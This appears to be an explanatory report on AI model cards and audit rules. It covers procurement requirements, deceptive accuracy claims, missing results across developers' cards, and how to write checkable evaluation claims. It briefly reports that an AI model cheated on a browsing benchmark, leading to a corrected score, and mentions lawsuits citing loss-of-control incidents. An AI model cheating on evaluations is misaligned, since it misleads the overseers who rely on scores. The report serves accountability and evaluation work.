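An assessor should read California's 2026 auditing laws and Illinois's SB 315 the same way. An audit helps a patient or a voter only if it covers the answers a model gives them, so the assessor should first check how the covered risks are defined. The assessor should also check who selects and pays the auditor, and whether the public can read the full report.

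Court action has had a similar emphasis so far. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. These incidents are not a test of OpenAI's HealthBench scores, though we may learn a lot from them about how carefully the company works.

### US federal purchasing rules

The US government's purchasing rules apply much more directly to everyday answers. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to apply an executive order on language models. The order's two principles require a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and not to manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology ("ideological neutrality").

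When an agency seeks bids for a language model, it must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- resources that help people use the product properly;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

The agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model. The optional items include the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. They also include system prompts, content filters, accuracy benchmark scores, comparisons across languages, features that make a model cite its sources, and any changes made by a reseller. Several of these would fill gaps in system cards, particularly for a buyer whose product adds its own prompt or filters.

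The memo's minimum is easy to meet because it doesn't require a political, medical or financial test. The memo only describes what cards often contain, such as evaluation scores and known risks. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has no political evaluation, but a vendor that supplied it would still have supplied a card. An agency that wants evidence of neutrality has to ask for the optional material, and the memo suggests that agencies may need to do so for models that serve the public.

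Under the memo, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memo doesn't require an outside auditor to confirm the vendor's test results, and agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

These rules cover models that agencies buy, including those inside other software. The memo encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems but does not require it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) cites the memo in a May 2026 acquisition letter. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

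### Misleading claims to customers

Consumer-protection law can apply to any subject, including health, money and politics. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. States have similar laws.

Two cases against smaller companies resemble disputes over system cards. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing. The result depended on the evaluation set, as in the dispute over 500 prompts, but customers could not tell that from the advertisement.

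In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals and had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed that when it advertises such a figure, it will either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim.

Caveats can protect a developer. OpenAI warns in its cards that its hard prompts don't represent average use, so it would be difficult to argue that OpenAI is promising a certain error rate. But other people may quote the number without the warning. If a supplier tells hospitals that its chatbot is "99.82% safe", based on a figure for single replies about self-harm on claude.ai, it is making a much broader claim than Anthropic did and would need its own evidence.

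## What cards leave out and how to write one that can be checked

An assessor can't refute a score that was never published. Such gaps are also hard to spot in a single card, because developers seldom list the tests they left out. An assessor can find them by comparing the card with the developer's previous card, rivals' cards and the developer's claims about the product.

### Comparing a card with its predecessor

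xAI changed how it measures political bias and then stopped reporting a result. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported a measure called "soft bias". A language model compared the answers to paired questions on political topics and gave each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. An average of 0.79 means that at least 58% of the pairs got the worst possible score, which is an unflattering result for a company to publish.

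The next year the company, by then called SpaceXAI, used a different measure. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports an "epistemic bias" rate of 20.4%, which covers both slanted framing and opinions the model volunteers where it should stay neutral. The drop from 0.79 to 20.4% doesn't show that the model improved, because the definition and the scale are both different and the card has no result for an older model on the new measure.

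SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports no political results. The introduction to its behaviour chapter still mentions neutrality, but the chapter now contains only tests of honesty under pressure and of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

SpaceXAI may have left out the political bias figure because it considered the issue less urgent for Grok 4.6's first users, who were programmers, office workers and API customers. It planned to add the model to its consumer apps and the social network X later. But an API customer can build a political chatbot at any time, and the result will matter more once the model is answering questions on X. An assessor should ask SpaceXAI whether it ran the test and, if so, request the figure.

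The Grok 4.5 card probably has a copying error in its scores for DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step web research. It reports 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, the same scores it gives them on RelBench, an unrelated database test. The Grok 4.6 card reports DeepSearchQA scores of 85.3% and 84.8% for the same two models.

Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected four results, including the one for self-harm, but its change log doesn't give the old values. Anthropic handled a correction to its Claude Sonnet 4.6 card better. In March 2026, it lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp from 74.72% to 74.01% because an improved detector had found nine more cases of cheating. Anthropic also disclosed that it had marked those nine answers wrong instead of rerunning the test.

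Checking Google's cards takes an extra step, because information that appears to be missing may be one or two links away. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for part of its content, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to a separate page for details of the evaluations. The previous model's card is easy to find because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a date for nearly every card.

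### Comparing the card with rivals' cards

A missing result can mean that the developer never ran the test or that it withheld the result. In 2025, Google released a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some time after people had begun using the model, and the card lacked key safety results. Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the omission suggested Google hadn't finished testing. He acknowledged that Google might instead have finished but be withholding the results until the model was available to everyone.

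Some catalogues already label gaps without implying that nobody did the work. AI Agent Index entries use "None found", and Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* listing marks blank fields with a note that the provider hasn't supplied the information.

The table below uses four labels:

- **Reported** means that a developer has published at least one measured result, with the month of the newest card in the comparison that has one.
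- **Not found** means that the cards compared contain no such result.
- **Not tested** requires the developer's own statement that it didn't run a test.
- **Unchecked** makes no claim either way.

All the dates are in 2026.

| Developer | Medical answers | Distress | Financial advice | Political fairness | Context features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported (September) | Reported (September) | Not found | Not found | Safety context reported (September); memory sources not found |
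| Anthropic | Reported (June) | Reported (July) | Not found | Reported (September) | Unchecked |
| xAI | Not found | Reported (August) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Google | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Meta | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released models since September, so the first step in checking a "not found" in their rows is to search the November cards. For Google, the search has to include the Gemini 4 Argon card, the separate safety report and any older cards that those two documents rely on.

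Financial advice is the clearest gap, because none of the three developers whose cards the table covers publishes a result on it. OpenAI comes closest with its High Stakes set, which combines finance with medicine and law. Two of xAI's rivals publish medical results and one publishes political results, so xAI can't easily argue that such tests are impractical.

Two cells marked "reported" may contain very different evidence. For distress, SpaceXAI gives a single failure rate of 0.84%, up from 0.50% for Grok 4.5. It sensibly counts it as a failure when a model refuses without pointing the user to help, or misses a hint that someone is in crisis. But the rate pools single prompts with longer conversations. Anthropic's models scored about 99% on single prompts and far lower on longer conversations, so a pooled rate could hide the same weakness in Grok.

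SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of prompts either. On 1,190 prompts, the two rates would mean 6 failures and then 10, a change that could easily be chance. On 11,900 prompts, they would mean 60 and then 100, and chance probably wouldn't explain the change.

### Comparing the card with the product's claims

An assessor can list every feature in the launch announcement, release notes and sales pages, write the matching test from the system card beside each one, and ask the developer about any feature without a test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant launch, for example, the list would have included the memory sources feature with no test beside it.

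For Grok 4.6, the list would include the add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel, where it is the default model. SpaceXAI promotes the model's score of 57.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It also warns that the model is not intended to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight and expert checks. The warning is reasonable, but most people who ask Grok about a pension in Excel will never open the model card. The relevant test would measure how often the model itself tells them to consult an expert, and the card reports no such result.

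A broad claim can also conflict with a result in the same document. SpaceXAI calls factual correctness core to its mission, but in its own test the rate of unsupported claims rose from 0.98% for Grok 4.5 to 1.7% for Grok 4.6. That is still lower than the 3.4% rate for Opus 4.8. The text beside the chart doesn't mention the increase, which someone upgrading from Grok 4.5 would want to know about.

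Developers sometimes apply one product's results to another. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing power for each answer, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It tests Pro separately where it believes the difference could matter. This is a fair way to save effort as long as readers can see which model each result came from. If a medical score was measured only on GPT-5.5, a buyer of Pro can only infer that Pro would score similarly.

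### What documentation studies measure

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) made a similar comparison across many more cards, covering the documentation of five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about evaluation under 52. An assessor who searches a card for one expected heading can therefore easily miss a result.

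The team then scored 50 models out of 100 points. A program searched the web for each item on a list, and three language models voted on whether the documentation was detailed, only mentioned the subject or was absent. The process cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The 50 models lost the most points for deceptive behaviour (148 in total), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model, so the models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost about three-quarters of the points available for deceptive behaviour.

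Mamirov and colleagues describe a list of 23 items, but their table contains 36. None covers the accuracy of medical answers, the suitability of financial advice or the use of memory. The closest items are hallucinations, worth four points, and fairness and bias, worth three. A developer could score 100% without publishing anything on most of the subjects in the coverage table.

A company that builds a product from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have only the model's card to rely on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 open-weight models most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

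To measure safety content, Chae and colleagues counted keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Words about information security appeared in the documentation for 288 models, and words about biased or homogenised output in that for 183, or 37%. The share reporting a measured result on bias must be lower, because a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" can match a keyword without reporting any test. Download counts predicted almost nothing about how thorough the documentation was, so a business can't assume that a popular model has a good card.

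The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) cites an analysis of 32,000 cards in which reporting was even worse. Only 17% had a limitations section and 15% an evaluation section. Most of the cards describe models from much smaller developers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures are weak evidence about the best-known chatbots.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a Stanford research centre, is a more demanding test than a keyword count. In its 2023 edition, ten major developers averaged 37 points out of 100 and the best scored 54, according to The AI Downside. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, shows how strictly the assessors mark. They rejected a passage about the role of usage data in training because it didn't directly address the indicator. They also gave xAI a zero on the indicator for how users learn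 that their data helps build the model.

All these methods reward disclosure, not safety. Mamirov and colleagues would give full marks to a developer that described a terrible result in full detail, and none to one that left an excellent result unpublished. Microsoft reports in its *Grok 4* listing that its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offers, with a higher risk of harmful content. Mamirov and colleagues later ranked Grok's developer among the best documented. Both findings can be right, and a hospital choosing a model would need to know both.

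### Writing a claim that others can check

If a developer writes that its model "handles financial questions responsibly", nobody can refute the claim, because it doesn't define a responsible answer or a financial question, or identify the product. The developer can make the claim checkable by specifying eight points. The entries below are invented examples for a test of advice on investing a lump sum.

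| Part of the claim | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a user mentions a circumstance that makes investing unwise, the reply takes it into account at least 90% of the time |
| Deployed configuration | The consumer app in English, November 2026 release, default system prompt and reasoning, web search on, memory off |
| Prompts | 600 new conversations by four financial planners, 150 for each of four circumstances |
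| Grader | Another company's language model. Two planners also judged 200 replies: the grader passed 4 of the 14 they rejected and failed 2 of the 186 they accepted |
| Result and uncertainty | 564 of 600 passed (94.0%), with a 95% confidence interval of 91.8% to 95.6% |
| Worst subgroup | Retired people living on savings: 129 of 150 (86.0%), interval 79.5% to 90.7% |
| Known failures | The model sometimes assumes a retired user has a salary. It also gave needless warnings in 7 of 200 matched conversations without any such circumstance |
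| What would make it false | 65 or more failures in 500 new conversations written and graded to the same published guide |

A card should state the release date of the configuration tested, because one product name can cover two versions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in August. It should also state who wrote or chose the prompts, because the result would mean something quite different if the developer had chosen 600 conversations that an older model failed.

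The grader's error rate affects how a reader should interpret the score. In the sample of 200, the grader passed 188 replies (94%) and the planners passed 186 (93%), so the overall score is only slightly too high. But the grader missed 4 of the 14 bad replies (29%), so a developer looking for dangerous answers should not rely on it alone. Reporting the error rate matters more as developers automate their testing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that most of that model's card is Claude evaluating Claude.

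A marketing department would most want to leave out the result for the worst subgroup. The 94% average supports the claim overall, but the evidence doesn't support it for retired people, because most of their interval lies below 90%. A bank with many retired customers would need the result for retired people more than the average. Mitchell and colleagues made the same argument in 2018 with their smile detector.

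The claim should include known failures even when there are few. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment chapter of its GPT-6 Astra card that seeing no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. The claim also reports needless warnings, because a model could pass all 600 conversations by advising everyone not to invest.

The last entry commits the developer to a result that would prove it wrong. If the true pass rate were exactly 90%, a test of 500 conversations would produce 65 or more failures only about 2% of the time. The developer should set the threshold of 65 before anyone runs the outside test, so that it can't change the number afterwards. To check the claim itself, thezvi suggests asking whether a model that passed every test for a property would really have that property. A model could pass this test without giving "responsible"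 financial advice in general, because the test doesn't cover tax facts, fraud or transactions, so the writer should keep to the narrower wording.

One sentence is enough for a summary: "In 600 test conversations in the November app, the model took circumstances that made investing unwise into account 94% of the time, but only 86% of the time for retired people." This is a line or two longer than the vague version, and a rival, a journalist or a regulator could test it.

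Published proposals for reporting standards can help with the format. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing a core of 20 to 30 fields both as a PDF and as a machine-readable file, so that anyone can compare hundreds of models automatically. The eight entries would fit into such a file.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each safety hazard a permanent identifier, as the software industry does with security flaws. The mistake about retired users' salaries would get a number, and the next card would have to list it as fixed or still open. Without an identifier, a developer can stop mentioning a weakness and few readers will notice, as with Grok's bias rate. Fixes would often be harder to confirm than in software, because a model that no longer makes a mistake in 100 attempts may still make it in the next thousand.

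### When withholding detail is justified

Developers have serious reasons not to publish everything. Publishing more detail can help people misuse a model, put test questions into later models' training data, expose users' private conversations and cost money. Mamirov and colleagues add that it can reveal trade secrets about training.

These reasons apply to some details far more than to others. The exact prompt that led a model to describe a method of suicide should stay private, along with the conversation it came from. But publishing the number of prompts, the grader's error rate, the confidence interval and the score for the worst subgroup wouldn't reveal an attack or a test question, and wouldn't identify anyone unless the subgroup is tiny. A developer already has the number of prompts when it calculates the score, so including that number takes almost no extra work.

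Misuse can also be a reason not to run a test. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that US law forbids developers to generate child sexual abuse images deliberately, even for a test, so they either test stand-in concepts or avoid the subject. "Not tested" is a good entry in a card when that reason is given beside it.

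Cost is a stronger objection when people do the grading. If two planners each spend six minutes per reply on 200 replies, the check in the example takes 40 hours of expert time. That is a small amount for a company with millions of users, but a card may contain dozens of scores. A developer could reasonably reserve human checks for the results that people's health or savings depend on.

Keeping some test items secret partly addresses the problem of training to the test. A developer could publish a random 100 of its 600 conversations and keep the other 500 secret. Outsiders would see what the test looks like, and comparing scores on the two sets would reveal contamination. If a later model scored 98% on the public items and 91% on the secret ones, it would probably have learned from the public items, and readers should trust only the 91%.

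The developer could still quietly replace difficult items in the secret set. To make such changes detectable, the developer would publish a cryptographic hash of the test file before running the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor could later check that the file still matched. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend hashes for tracking training data, and hashes would work just as well for tests. The auditor also has to read the items, because a hash can't show that they were fair to begin with.

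Test items are safer when someone other than the developer holds them. Anthropic's corrected ARC-AGI-1 score for Claude Opus 4.5 came from a semi-private set that the test's organisers keep. Even then, the prompts usually pass through the developer's servers whenever its model answers them, so the organisers need the developer to agree not to store the prompts or train on them. The organisers should also replace some items regularly.

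Confidential access for auditors suits material that can never be public, such as real conversations about suicide. The auditor can reread a sample, recount the failures and check the grader. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of checking for themselves, so the public statement should be specific. "An auditor reread 300 of the replies that our grader passed and found that 9 broke our policy" gives readers a miss rate of 3% without revealing anything users wrote, while "An independent expert reviewed our safety tests" adds little.
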